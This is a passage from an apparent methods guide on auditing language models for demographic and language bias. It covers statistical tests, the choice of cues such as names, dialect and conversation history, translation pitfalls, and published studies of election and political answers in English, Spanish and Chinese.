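For the first group, that gives (0.48 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.30. People have to label a sample of replies to estimate the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge this poor flags 30 percent of replies, it takes about 200 labels to narrow the true rate to a range of ten percentage points.

The correction goes wrong if the judge makes more mistakes on one group's replies. Suppose 20 percent of replies in each group are harmful, and the judge catches 90 percent of those in both groups. If it also wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless replies in one group and 20 percent in the other, it will flag 42 and 34 percent of all replies, an eight-point gap when the true rates are equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem in comparisons between two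 models and found a case in which the corrected estimate showed a difference in the wrong direction with high confidence. The same arithmetic applies to two groups of users, so the labeled sample needs enough replies from each group to estimate the judge's error rates separately.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label data for 37 tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by showing one that didn't exist. Newer models probably do better, though even very accurate models in the study led to such errors. By deliberately picking among models and a few rewordings of the instructions, the researchers could also produce a false positive for 94 percent of the hypotheses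 where there was no effect. An auditor should therefore choose the judge and its instructions before seeing any results. Using 100 human labels and no model kept false positives to around 10 percent, so for a small audit it may be best to skip the judge and read the replies.

### Measuring the gap

For scores such as salaries, the usual measure is the mean difference, the average of A's score minus B's score over all matched pairs. Dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, gives an effect size called Cohen's d, which lets auditors compare results on different scales.

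For yes-or-no outcomes, auditors compare rates. This table uses invented figures for a model that decided whether to interview an applicant in 400 matched pairs, with the name A in one version and B in the other.

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 200 | 24 | 224 |
| A: no | 10 | 166 | 176 |
| Total | 210 | 190 | 400 |

The model said yes to A in 56 percent of cases and to B in 52.5 percent. Two measures summarize this:

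outcome ratio = rate of the worse-off group / rate of the better-off group = 52.5 / 56 ≈ 0.94

demographic parity difference = highest group rate − lowest group rate = 3.5 percentage points

The four-fifths rule, from American employment guidelines issued in 1978, treats a ratio below 0.80 between two groups' approval rates as a warning sign. This ratio can mislead when nearly everyone is approved. If a model approves 98 percent of one group and 96 percent of another, the ratio is 0.98, well above the threshold, but the second group is rejected twice as often.

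The demographic parity difference has a different weakness. It grows with the number of groups. Alexander and colleagues compared up to six groups with 20 simulated people in each. If everyone in six groups had chosen by coin flip, the highest and lowest rates would still differ by about 28 points on average. The researchers allowed for this by simulating what chance alone would produce.

### Testing the gap

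In the invented audit, 366 of the 400 pairs got the same answer twice and reveal nothing about who is favored. That leaves 24 pairs that favored only A and 10 that favored only B. If the name made no difference, each of these 34 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

z = (24 − 10) / √(24 + 10) ≈ 2.4

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, meaning that if the model had no preference, chance would produce a split at least this lopsided about 16 times in 1,000. For this number of unequal pairs, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) recommends a more cautious version of the test, which gives 0.026. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.7 to 6.3 points.

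Matching makes a big difference here. If the auditor had sent 400 applications under A's name and 400 unrelated ones under B's, with the same totals, p would have been about 0.32.

The invented gap has a p-value of 0.016, so it is significant by the usual standard of 0.05. But the auditor might also have compared other names, jobs and models, for 20 comparisons in all. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 64 percent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025. By that threshold, the invented gap is no longer significant.

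Bonferroni is strict, and with many tests it will miss real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and allows the seventh smallest of 20, for instance, to be as high as 0.05 × 7/20, or 0.0175. The invented result would therefore survive if at least six of the other comparisons had smaller p-values. With either method, the auditor has to count every comparison, including those that found no significant difference. Alexander and colleagues say they did not correct for multiple comparisons. For each of 804 combinations of activity and group, they had a model write up to four scenarios, stopping when one showed a significant difference. This produced 506 cases. Chance alone could have produced up to about 150, so most are probably real, but nobody can tell which.

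### Why 100 repetitions are not 100 cases

Suppose an auditor sends one résumé 100 times under each of two names, A and B, and the model returns yes 70 times for A and 50 times for B. This is good evidence that the model treats the two names differently on that résumé, but hardly any evidence about other résumés, because something in this one, perhaps a town or a club, might affect how the model responds to the name. Using 100 different résumés would average out these effects. Treating repeated answers as separate cases is called pseudoreplication, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against it. The problem is more obvious at temperature 0, where running the prompt again mostly returns the same answer.

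*AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway a model's judgments, shows how much this can matter. It had 8,387 measurements, but they came from only 63 test items, or about 133 per item. A standard formula gives the number of independent measurements they are worth:

effective sample size = measurements / (1 + (measurements per item − 1) × ICC)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation that comes from differences between items. Here it was only 0.066, yet the effective sample size comes to about 870. Repeating the same 63 items indefinitely could not have raised the effective sample size above about 950.

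One solution is to average the repetitions and count each item once. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with roughly 2 billion data points, which would otherwise have made almost any difference look significant. A mixed-effects model is more flexible. It extends the kind of sum that Geiger and colleagues used for salaries:

score = baseline + group effect + résumé effect + name effect + remaining variation

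The group effect is the gap the auditor wants to measure. The résumé and name effects are "random", meaning that the statistical model estimates how much résumés and names vary in general and accounts for this when calculating the uncertainty of the group effect. For example, if a single Black-sounding name does unusually badly, the model attributes much of the difference to that name rather than to race. In a matched design, the gap may also vary from one résumé to the next, and the auditor needs to add a term for that (a "random slope"), or the result will look too certain.

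Ignoring the grouping usually makes results look stronger than they are. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports a test statistic of 15.65 from a simple test, but between 3.86 and 6.81 from mixed-effects models. The lower figures are for only one language model. The finding holds up, but the paper wrongly describes the simple test as the conservative one.

### When an audit finds no difference

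An audit may find no significant gap because the model is fair or because the audit was too small. The smallest detectable effect helps distinguish these cases. It is the gap that an audit would have an 80 percent chance of finding, about 2.8 times the standard error (the typical amount by which chance throws off the estimate). In the invented audit, the standard error is 1.45 points, so the smallest detectable effect is about 4 points, or 5.6 with the Bonferroni threshold. The audit would probably have missed a true gap of 2 points. Detecting a gap that small would have taken about 1,650 pairs, even without the correction. For designs with repeated prompts, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) recommends simulating the whole analysis instead, because formulas like this one assume independent cases.

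An auditor needs an equivalence test to show that a gap is negligible. The auditor first decides how large a gap would matter, say 5 points, and then checks whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between -5 and 5 points. In the invented audit this interval runs from 1.1 to 5.9 points, so the test fails. The audit was too small either to establish a difference that remains significant after correction or to rule out one that matters.

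To check whether the analysis works, an auditor can plant a disparity of known size in the data, for example by changing 5 percent of B's "yes" answers to "no", and see whether the analysis detects it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish a planted difference of 0.10 from zero. Planting a disparity in the answers tests only the steps after the model has replied. If the model never recognized the name as a sign of race, the check would still succeed, but the audit would find nothing.

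### Small gaps and many users

Statistical significance depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the gap. The invented gap of 3.5 points was not significant after correction, but the 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo would be significant after almost any correction (z of more than 13), because they tested 24,024 pairs. Conventional labels for effect sizes don't show whether a gap matters, because they ignore what is at stake. By Cohen's convention, a d of 0.2 is "small" whether the outcome is a film recommendation or a place in an emergency room.

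Translating the gap into numbers of people is more useful. If an employer used a model with a 2.12-point gap to screen 200 applicants with Black-sounding names, about four fewer would get an interview. If many employers used it to screen a million such applications, about 21,000 fewer would lead to interviews. One such applicant who applied for 50 jobs through the model would lose about one interview on average. These figures assume that real applications resemble the test prompts and that employers follow the model's advice. An audit of the model alone cannot confirm either assumption.

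Some auditors use fixed limits to decide whether a gap is acceptable. Yashwant and colleagues label each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail". An outcome ratio of 0.94 would pass. But they also measure how often changing a person's identity moves them on or off a shortlist, and fail a system if this happens more than 10 percent of the time. In the invented audit, the decision changed in 34 of 400 pairs, or 8.5 percent, which they would label "investigate". Yashwant and colleagues insist on setting these limits before computing any results.

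## What changes when the prompt signals a different person?

An audit measures how a model's responses differ between prompts, so an auditor who wants to know how the model treats Black users has to choose text that signals a Black user. A first name, a dialect, the user's earlier messages or a statement such as "I am a Black man" can each do this, but each also gives the model other information.

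*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an audit's result can depend on the way a prompt signals gender. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" to a health question when the prompt gave no sign of who was asking. When the user stated a gender, the answer was "no" for women, men and non-binary people. When the user gave a name instead, only the man's name got a "yes". When the prompt included an earlier conversation, all three groups got a "yes". An auditor could have reported a gender gap using names, but not using stated gender or earlier conversations.

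### First names

Salinas and colleagues used their 42 templates to ask GPT-4 what to offer for a used bicycle, who would win a chess match or an election, how early a team would draft an athlete, and what to pay a new employee. The answers mostly disadvantaged people with Black-sounding or female names, and names that suggested Black women got the worst results. The exception was basketball, where the answers favored Black athletes. The pattern held across most of the names and was not caused by a few outliers. Models from Google, Meta and Mistral gave similar results.

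The gaps depended on what else the prompt contained. When the prompt mentioned only a bicycle, GPT-4 suggested much lower offers to Black sellers. Adding the make and model shrank the gap. For a house, however, adding a description created a racial gap, and some replies stated the assumption that a white seller lived in a more expensive neighborhood. When the prompt gave an estimated market value, the differences nearly disappeared. GPT-4 seems to have used the name as a clue to the price when the prompt contained no better one.

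Besides class, names suggest a person's generation and region, and sometimes whether they are an immigrant. Someone who compares Greg Baker with Hiroshi Tanaka is varying how foreign the person seems as well as their race. Using several names per group reduces the influence of any single name's quirks, but not of anything all the group's names share.

Newer name audits have often found less bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, from November 2026, covers a field where human care has a poor record on equal treatment. In one emergency-department study it cites, 45 percent of women received an opioid, compared with 56 percent of men with similar pain scores.

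The researchers first gave four small open models six cases of acute pain, such as a broken thighbone. They presented each case under eight identities (four races and two sexes), either stating race and sex or giving only a name, with two names per group. Each model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. A second study tested 17 models in 24 configurations, such as with reasoning on or off, and added 50 cases written by a clinician, producing 58,080 answers.

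In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61 to 100 percent of their answers. A copied rating can't show bias, so the researchers removed it from the cases. The market value in the bicycle prompt may have had a similar effect.

In the second study, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points, while a clinically important change is about two points. The largest difference in how often a model offered an opioid was 10 percentage points, in favor of Black men. Six differences remained significant after a looser correction within a single configuration. All six came from prompts that stated the patient's race and favored Black patients. Changing the patient's identity altered the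 answer only slightly more often than sending the same prompt again.

This evidence is strong for pain ratings in short, structured answers but weaker for opioids. The first study could not rule out differences of about 20 points, and in the second, 9 of the 17 configurations tested on the clinician's cases offered the white male patient an opioid at least 95 percent of the time. When a model offers opioids to nearly every patient, there is little room for a difference between patients to appear. Recommendations also varied far more between models than between patients. On the same cases, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose for the white male patient 6 percent of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B did so 93 percent of the time.

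When names signaled the patient's race and gender, Gemma rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Almost all of this difference came from one of the two white men. Other patients scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh. These differences are tiny and the researchers did not test them formally, but if they had used only Greg Baker, they might have been misled into reporting that the model favored minorities and women.

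### Dialect

An auditor can add a name to any request, but signaling a dialect means rewording the request itself. In the best-known early study, *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models the same statements in Standard American English and African American English and had them describe the speaker. The models chose more negative adjectives for speakers of African American English.

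The same models were comparatively positive about African Americans when the prompt mentioned race outright. Haq and Saldías (2026) note in *Dialect vs Demographics* that this contrast was sharpest in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4. They suggest that such training suppresses the response to an explicit label but not the response to dialect. If that is generally true, naming a dialect should have less effect than writing in it.

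Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found the opposite. They paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and North Frisian, with standard German translations. Their prompts described two writers, either by showing a passage from each or by stating only that one wrote in standard German and the other in a dialect such as Alemannic. Ten models then matched adjectives to the writers and made decisions about them, such as which one should visit a career-fair stall hiring psychiatrists and which should visit one hiring farmworkers.

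The models showed bias whether the prompt named the dialect or was written in it, but they showed more when the prompt named it. In the decision task, 52 of 60 comparisons between the two methods were statistically significant, and naming had the stronger effect in 88 percent of those. In the adjective task, 44 were significant, and naming had the stronger effect in 70 percent of those. When the dialect was named, Gemma 3 27B made the stereotyped choice in about 96 percent of education-related decisions.

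Bui and colleagues also tested whether models simply treat dialect as bad spelling. They randomly corrupted about half the words in the standard German texts, and on most traits the dialect produced more bias than the errors did. But their scores probably overstate how differently the models would treat two separate users. Each prompt asked the model to choose between the writers, so even a slight association could decide the answer nearly every time.

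Dutch evidence is similar but harder to interpret. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) examines a street language that mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and others. Seven models assigned words such as "doekoe" (money) to one of two names, one of which suggested a migration background. On a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no association, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. Naming the language varieties and the ethnic backgrounds raised the scores by 0.36 on average.

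Those prompts added both labels at once, so the increase may have come from the ethnic label and not from the name of the language. The association is partly accurate, since Straattaal developed among migrants. The Dutch people in the study made the same connection. The task measures what models associate with the words, but it doesn't test whether models give worse answers to people who use them.

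The German study is therefore the better test, and it shows that explicit labels don't always hide bias. Bui and colleagues point out that safety work often focuses on racism and sexism and overlooks dialect. This could explain why the word "Black" prompts a careful answer and "Bavarian" does not, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

### Earlier conversation

Chatbots normally process a user's earlier messages along with the latest one. Weeber and colleagues consider this history the most realistic cue, because every message after the first comes with one. It is also the hardest to interpret, since two people's conversations differ in topic, length, mood and much else.

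*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) took its histories from real conversations by Americans who had reported their race and gender. One Black man had asked about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power. If a model then recommends an unusually high salary, it may be responding to the car rather than his race or gender. In one of the paper's two datasets, people from different groups had opened with the same question, which reduces this problem. Another option is to have a model write the conversations, but Weeber and colleagues cite evidence that models writing as members of a racial group exaggerate racial markers and fall back on stereotypes.

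### Explicit labels

Adding a label such as "I am a Black man" changes little in the prompt besides the stated identity. But people rarely introduce themselves this way, and the label can make the prompt look like a test for bias.

Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, put 30 career questions to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B under eight identities, for example "a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused anybody, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed the differences in how they answered. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", with younger men, and the emotional tone of Llama's answers varied more widely between groups.

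Labels can affect refusals too. Haq and Saldías had two small open models complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English, they almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text but more negative. The dialect came from a single invented line, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" in the African American version. The plain control was much more formal, so the casual tone may explain part of the effect.

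Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, used labels to study gender, caste and place in India. GPT-4o gave financial advice to 31,734 invented people and estimated each person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following the advice. One set of prompts varied gender along with age, education, employment and rural or urban residence. A second set added caste, and a third used 777 Indian districts.

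In the first set, GPT-4o's estimates of total resources before the advice averaged 264,700 rupees for men and 165,400 for women, a gap of 60 percent. After the advice, the averages were 386,900 and 263,600, a gap of 47 percent. The median for men was only 8 percent higher than for women before the advice and 20 percent higher after it, so a minority of profiles with very large estimates strongly influenced the averages.

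About four-fifths of the final gap existed before the advice. Women's estimated resources grew by a larger proportion than men's, 59 percent compared with 46. The headline figures therefore mostly reflect GPT-4o's initial estimates about the person asking, and only partly the effect it predicted its advice would have.

Caste labels also had large effects. India's government uses the categories Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes for historically disadvantaged groups, and "General" for everyone else. Compared with General profiles, average resources after the advice were about 114,000 rupees (roughly 40 percent) lower for Scheduled Castes, 113,000 rupees (also roughly 40 percent) lower for Scheduled Tribes, and 73,000 rupees (roughly 25 percent) lower for Other Backward Classes. When the prompt did not mention caste, the estimates were close to those for General profiles,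 so GPT-4o treated Indians as relatively advantaged by default.

Adding a district seemed to shrink the gender gap after the advice from 47 to 8 percent. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it doesn't know where somebody lives. A simpler possible explanation for much of the change is that the district set left out older people. The published counts imply that everyone in that set was the same age, and the low wealth estimates suggest they were young. In the first set, which covered ages 18 to 70, average starting wealth was about 13,700 rupees for 25-year-olds and 699,000 for 70-year-olds, and the gender gap grew with age.

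Mahajan also used an LLM judge to compare the advice itself. By the judge's assessments, GPT-4o more often steered men toward investing and starting businesses, and women toward cautious saving, community support and working from home. A human review of 200 cases agreed with 97 percent of the judge's assessments, although a keyword count showed little difference in topics. Men's and women's advice had an average text similarity of 0.44, where 1 is identical. That number is hard to interpret because Mahajan sent each prompt only once, and two answers to the same prompt might have differed as much.

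### The same group, signaled in four ways

Tonneau and colleagues compared all four cues directly, using 14.8 million prompts. They expanded 501 questions from earlier research into 4,440 about whether to seek medical care, 5,000 about what salary to ask for and 5,000 about whether something was illegal. They chose questions whose answers should not depend on the user's race or gender, such as whether an employer in New Hampshire must pay overtime. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

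| Cue | Example for a Black user | What else it carries | How often GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | A note that the user's name is Tyrone | Class, age, region | 9 to 36 percent, depending on the list of names |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | Informality, simpler sentences, region | 10 percent |
| Earlier conversation | A question about a Cadillac Escalade | Topic, length, mood | Under 2 percent |
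| Explicit label | A note that the user is a Black male | Little else | 99 percent |

For each question, the researchers measured how far each cue moved the answer from the one given with no cue. They then correlated these shifts between pairs of cues. A correlation (r) of 1 means that two cues moved the answers to the same questions in the same direction and proportions, and 0 means that their effects were unrelated.

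Results from three lists of names correlated almost perfectly (r of about 0.99), although the lists had few names in common. Results from the two collections of conversations also correlated closely (0.92). The correlation was lower between different kinds of cue, at about 0.84 between names and explicit labels, 0.7 between conversations and the other cues, and 0.49 between dialect and the others.

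The 0.99 correlation does not mean that name lists measure race reliably. The shifts for Black names and white names also correlated at about 0.99, so most of what the lists had in common was probably the effect of adding any name. Names and labels also both appeared in a bracketed "memory" note, which may have affected responses itself and raised the correlation between them. Across all the cues, the kind of cue mattered more than the race it was supposed to signal. Responses to Black and white users correlated at 0.98 when the cue was of the same kind, while responses to the same group correlated at only 0.66 when the kind of cue differed.

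The racial gap depended on which cue signaled race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced gaps in opposite directions that chance could not easily explain. The same was true of gender. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the gap's direction 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, though, because no cue gives the "true" effect of being Black.

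One reason is that the cues differ in how clearly they signal race. GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more when it inferred that a user was Black than when it inferred that the user was white. If a name leads to that inference only 10 percent of the time, the average gap will be about $124. An explicit label would show nearly the full $1,239 gap. The researchers measured these inferences by asking the models to guess the user's race, which may not reflect what a model infers when it answers an ordinary question.

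The wording also has effects unrelated to race. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $254 lower for each additional school grade of reading difficulty. The dialect prompts were easier to read than the standard English ones, which would tend to raise the recommended salary for the "Black" version. An effect like this can reverse a small racial gap. OLMo 2 never inferred that a dialect user was Black, yet its outcomes for dialect users ranged from 8 percent lower to 8 percent higher, depending on the task.

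The comparison group changes as well. When researchers vary names, they compare Black users with users who have white-sounding names, but when they vary dialect, they compare users who write in the dialect with users who write standard English, many of whom are also Black.

Weeber and colleagues found similar instability in 10.5 million answers from seven models, using six cues and a wider range of tasks. Average answers correlated strongly between cues, but the differences between groups changed with the cue, and explicit labels tended to produce larger differences. The two studies aren't fully independent, because they took some of their questions from the same earlier dataset. Still, both results make it hard to defend a general claim about how a model treats a group when the audit used only one cue.

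Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting each one separately and checking what else each one signals. An auditor with a particular use in mind can also start from the cues the model will receive in that use. An employer screening résumés should test names, while a public advice service should probably test prompts written the way its clients write.

### When is a different answer reasonable?

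Tonneau and colleagues distinguish bias from personalization, in which a model adapts to a user's characteristics. The distinction is easy to apply to overtime law but much harder to apply to financial advice.

There is a case for adapting answers to a user's demographic group. Weeber and colleagues cite evidence that this can make answers more helpful. Salinas and colleagues imagine a model that gives more conservative investment advice to racial minorities. Low-risk investments generally suit people with less money, and race correlates with wealth, so minority investors might do better on average with this model than with one that ignored the correlation. One could defend GPT-4o's advice to Indian women in the same way, since someone with almost no savings probably needs an emergency fund before she needs shares.

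An average is a poor guide to the particular woman asking. If her savings matter, the model can respond with a question about them. In Mahajan's audit, the gap persisted even when the prompts stated education and employment, and in rupees it was largest among people with jobs. A woman who receives only cautious advice cannot know what a man would have received. Salinas and colleagues argue that even a justifiable difference should result from a deliberate decision that accounts for stigma and paternalism. Nobody appears to have made such a decision about GPT-4o's advice to Indian women.

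The argument for personalization also applies only when the prompt describes the user. In the bicycle prompts, the name belonged to the seller. Suggesting a lower offer to a Black seller doesn't adapt the answer to anyone's needs, and the seller may get less money if the buyer follows the advice. The same goes for job applicants. Patients are more complicated, because sex can be medically relevant even when the user is a doctor.

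An auditor can often test whether a model is using a group label as a proxy for another fact by stating that fact in the prompt. In the bicycle prompts, stating the market value removed nearly all of the gap. For financial advice, the auditor could state the person's income, savings and goals and then vary only gender. If the advice becomes the same, the model had been inferring the person's finances from gender, and a company could largely fix the problem by having its chatbot ask about them. If women still receive more cautious advice, it is much harder to call the difference helpful.

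## What changes when the question is asked in another language?

An auditor who changes Emily to Lakisha in a prompt leaves every other word the same. Testing whether a model serves Spanish speakers as well as English speakers requires translating the whole prompt, and the two versions will never mean exactly the same thing. Switching dialects raises a similar problem, but a dialect prompt keeps much of the original vocabulary.

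Some audits compare languages directly, for example by asking the same question about voting in English and in Spanish. Others compare groups within each language, such as by swapping the names of countries in a Chinese sentence, and then check whether the gaps between groups resemble those in English. A bad translation distorts a direct comparison more, because it affects only one of the answers being compared.

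### Why a translated prompt is not an exact match

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots on election questions in English and Spanish for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization. The researchers published their prompts, so readers can see what changed in translation. Most of the English and Spanish prompts match closely, but some do not.

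The most obvious problem is that questions can lose content in translation. One English prompt includes the question "Can I vote by mail in Michigan?" and then a second question about whether the voter has to request a ballot before every election. The Spanish version has only the question of whether the voter can vote by mail. At least nine of the 150 ordinary questions lost either a follow-up question or the name of the state.

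Translation can change a question's connotation even when it preserves the content. In Spanish, "Why is Colorado against cleaning its voter rolls?" became a question about why Colorado refuses to purge them ("se niega a purgar"), which describes both the state and the procedure more harshly.

Spanish also requires choices that English doesn't. "I'm a US citizen" became "Soy ciudadano estadounidense", the masculine form, although a woman would normally write "ciudadana". In an audit that also tested for gender bias, this would be an unintended cue. "Do you think" became "crees", which addresses the chatbot informally, rather than the formal "cree".

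Finally, the language may suggest where the user lives. A voting question in Spanish could come from Mexico, Spain or Arizona. To deal with this, the researchers named the state in nearly every prompt and made each request appear to come from that state. The Spanish version of a Utah question omitted the word "Utah", so only the apparent location showed which state's rules applied.

### Checking a translation

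In back-translation, a second translator who hasn't seen the original turns the Spanish prompt back into English, and the auditor compares the two English versions. This would have caught the missing Michigan question, and it works for auditors who don't speak Spanish. But "ciudadano" comes back as "citizen" and "crees" as "you think", so the auditor would see a match and miss that the Spanish is masculine and informal.

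A native speaker can catch those problems, along with phrases nobody would use. The reviewer still can't make "ciudadano" neutral, so the auditor may have to send both forms and treat them as separate conditions. Even a reviewed translation may not be equivalent to the original. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) translated the prompts for *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* with DeepL and had native speakers check them. They still warn that political terms carry different connotations across languages and that some of their language effects may come from the translation.

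An auditor could also start with prompts that local people wrote. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took real Chinese questions from ChatGPT conversations and two question-and-answer websites, then translated them into English for comparison. This ensures that the Chinese is natural, though the English is now a translation. An auditor could instead collect separate questions from speakers of each language. That would show realistically what each group receives, but the groups might ask about different things, so the audit could no longer isolate the effect of language.

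Even a perfect translation is a rewording, and rewording a prompt within one language can also change the answer. An auditor therefore needs several paraphrases in each language to judge whether answers differ more between languages than between paraphrases. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used three paraphrases per language on some of its 24 political issues. Among the models with results for translated prompts, translation changed stances more than any of the other prompting methods it tested.

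### Three ways for answers to differ

When a question is asked in another language, a model can answer less accurately, take a different position on a contested matter, or refuse to answer. An auditor should measure these changes separately because one can occur without the others.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. The models framed their answers in line with the Chinese state's position in 16.0 percent of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.9 percent of responses to English ones. But they refused fewer of the Chinese prompts (3.4 percent) than the English ones (4.9 percent). An auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that the models were more open in Chinese.

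The measures also need different kinds of evidence. An auditor needs a correct answer to judge accuracy, but a contested question may have no agreed answer. The audit can then show only that the model's position depends on the language. *Red AI?* (2023), an early comparison of GPT-3.5's answers to 533 political questions in English and Chinese, likewise scored the content of the answers separately from their sentiment.

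### Election questions in English and Spanish

De la Fuente and colleagues collected their answers in June 2026, ahead of the American midterm elections. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as how to register, and five leading questions that introduced false or misleading claims, for example about voting by noncitizens. They put all 200 questions to six models in both languages, for a total of 2,400 answers. A Python program collected the answers from five of the models. Meta offered no comparable API, so analysts entered the 400 prompts for its model, Muse Spark, by hand.

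The team used official sources to write a complete answer to each ordinary question. A language model then flagged possible errors in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts made the final judgments.

Answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete 71 percent of the time in English and 55 percent of the time in Spanish. The difference is 16 percentage points, not 16 percent as the report's summary states, so Spanish speakers received over a fifth fewer good answers. Nearly two-thirds of the decline came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. Outdated or wrong answers rose from 12 percent in English to 18 percent in Spanish.

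All six models did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89 to 82 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 64 to 40 percent and Muse Spark from 61 to 38 percent. The researchers sent each prompt only once, so the results for individual models are rough. GPT-5.5's gap, based on 150 questions in each language, could be due to chance, but the overall gap almost certainly isn't. It would be nearly three times its standard error even if the six models' answers to each question were counted as a single answer.

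The lost content can't explain the overall gap, either. Suppose that all nine faulty translations caused every model to give an incomplete answer in Spanish where it would otherwise have given a complete one. That would account for only 6 of the 16 points. (The published lists may not be an exact record of what the team sent, since the English list for Texas contains only 14 of the 15 ordinary questions.)

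Some of the detailed results are less certain. On the question about voting by mail, 42 percent of Spanish answers were complete, 35 points below the English figure. Two of the ten Spanish versions lacked the follow-up question, so translation could account for up to 20 of those points.

Models sometimes answered without searching the web, which may partly explain the gap. Only a third of answers that cited no sources were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. On the leading questions, about one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with roughly 3 percent of English ones.

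The models rejected the false claims in the leading questions about equally often, 91 percent of the time in English and 89 percent in Spanish. Spanish speakers got less complete voting instructions, but they weren't noticeably more likely to have a chatbot endorse a false claim about fraud. This result is somewhat less certain, because a language model did the scoring and analysts checked only 5 percent of it. The Spanish answers also pointed to official sources less often, 69 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent in English.

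The gap in accuracy dates back to at least 2024, when Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported on a test of five models with 25 questions in English and Spanish. According to the Latin Times, more than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43 percent of the English ones. The newer test used different questions and scoring, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed.

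### Positions that depend on the language

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated each pair of answers into one language, removed the labels and had nine research assistants choose the answer that was more favorable to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time.

The researchers also included control questions that weren't about China, and on those the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt only about half the time. If GPT-3.5 were more positive about everything in Chinese, or if translation made answers sound more positive, the control questions should have shown a similar difference.

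Messing (2026), a co-author, later repeated the main tests on current models. All still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training data. They found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in a large public training dataset shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 percent. The problem may be worse in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur.

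To test whether such text could have this effect, the researchers continued training an older open model, Llama 2 13B, on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect. State media can therefore shift a model's answers, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

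The pattern extends beyond China. The researchers looked at 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a particular language. The less free a country's press was, the more favorable models were to its government in the local language relative to English. Messing reports a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and this difference for current models. Countries with a free press differ from others in many ways, so the correlation is weaker evidence about the cause than the training experiment is.

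A model can be slanted in both languages, so English isn't a neutral standard. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was overwhelmingly favorable to China in English as well as Chinese. Comparing only its English and Chinese answers would have underestimated the slant. Messing detected it by comparing DeepSeek's answers with those of other models in the same language.

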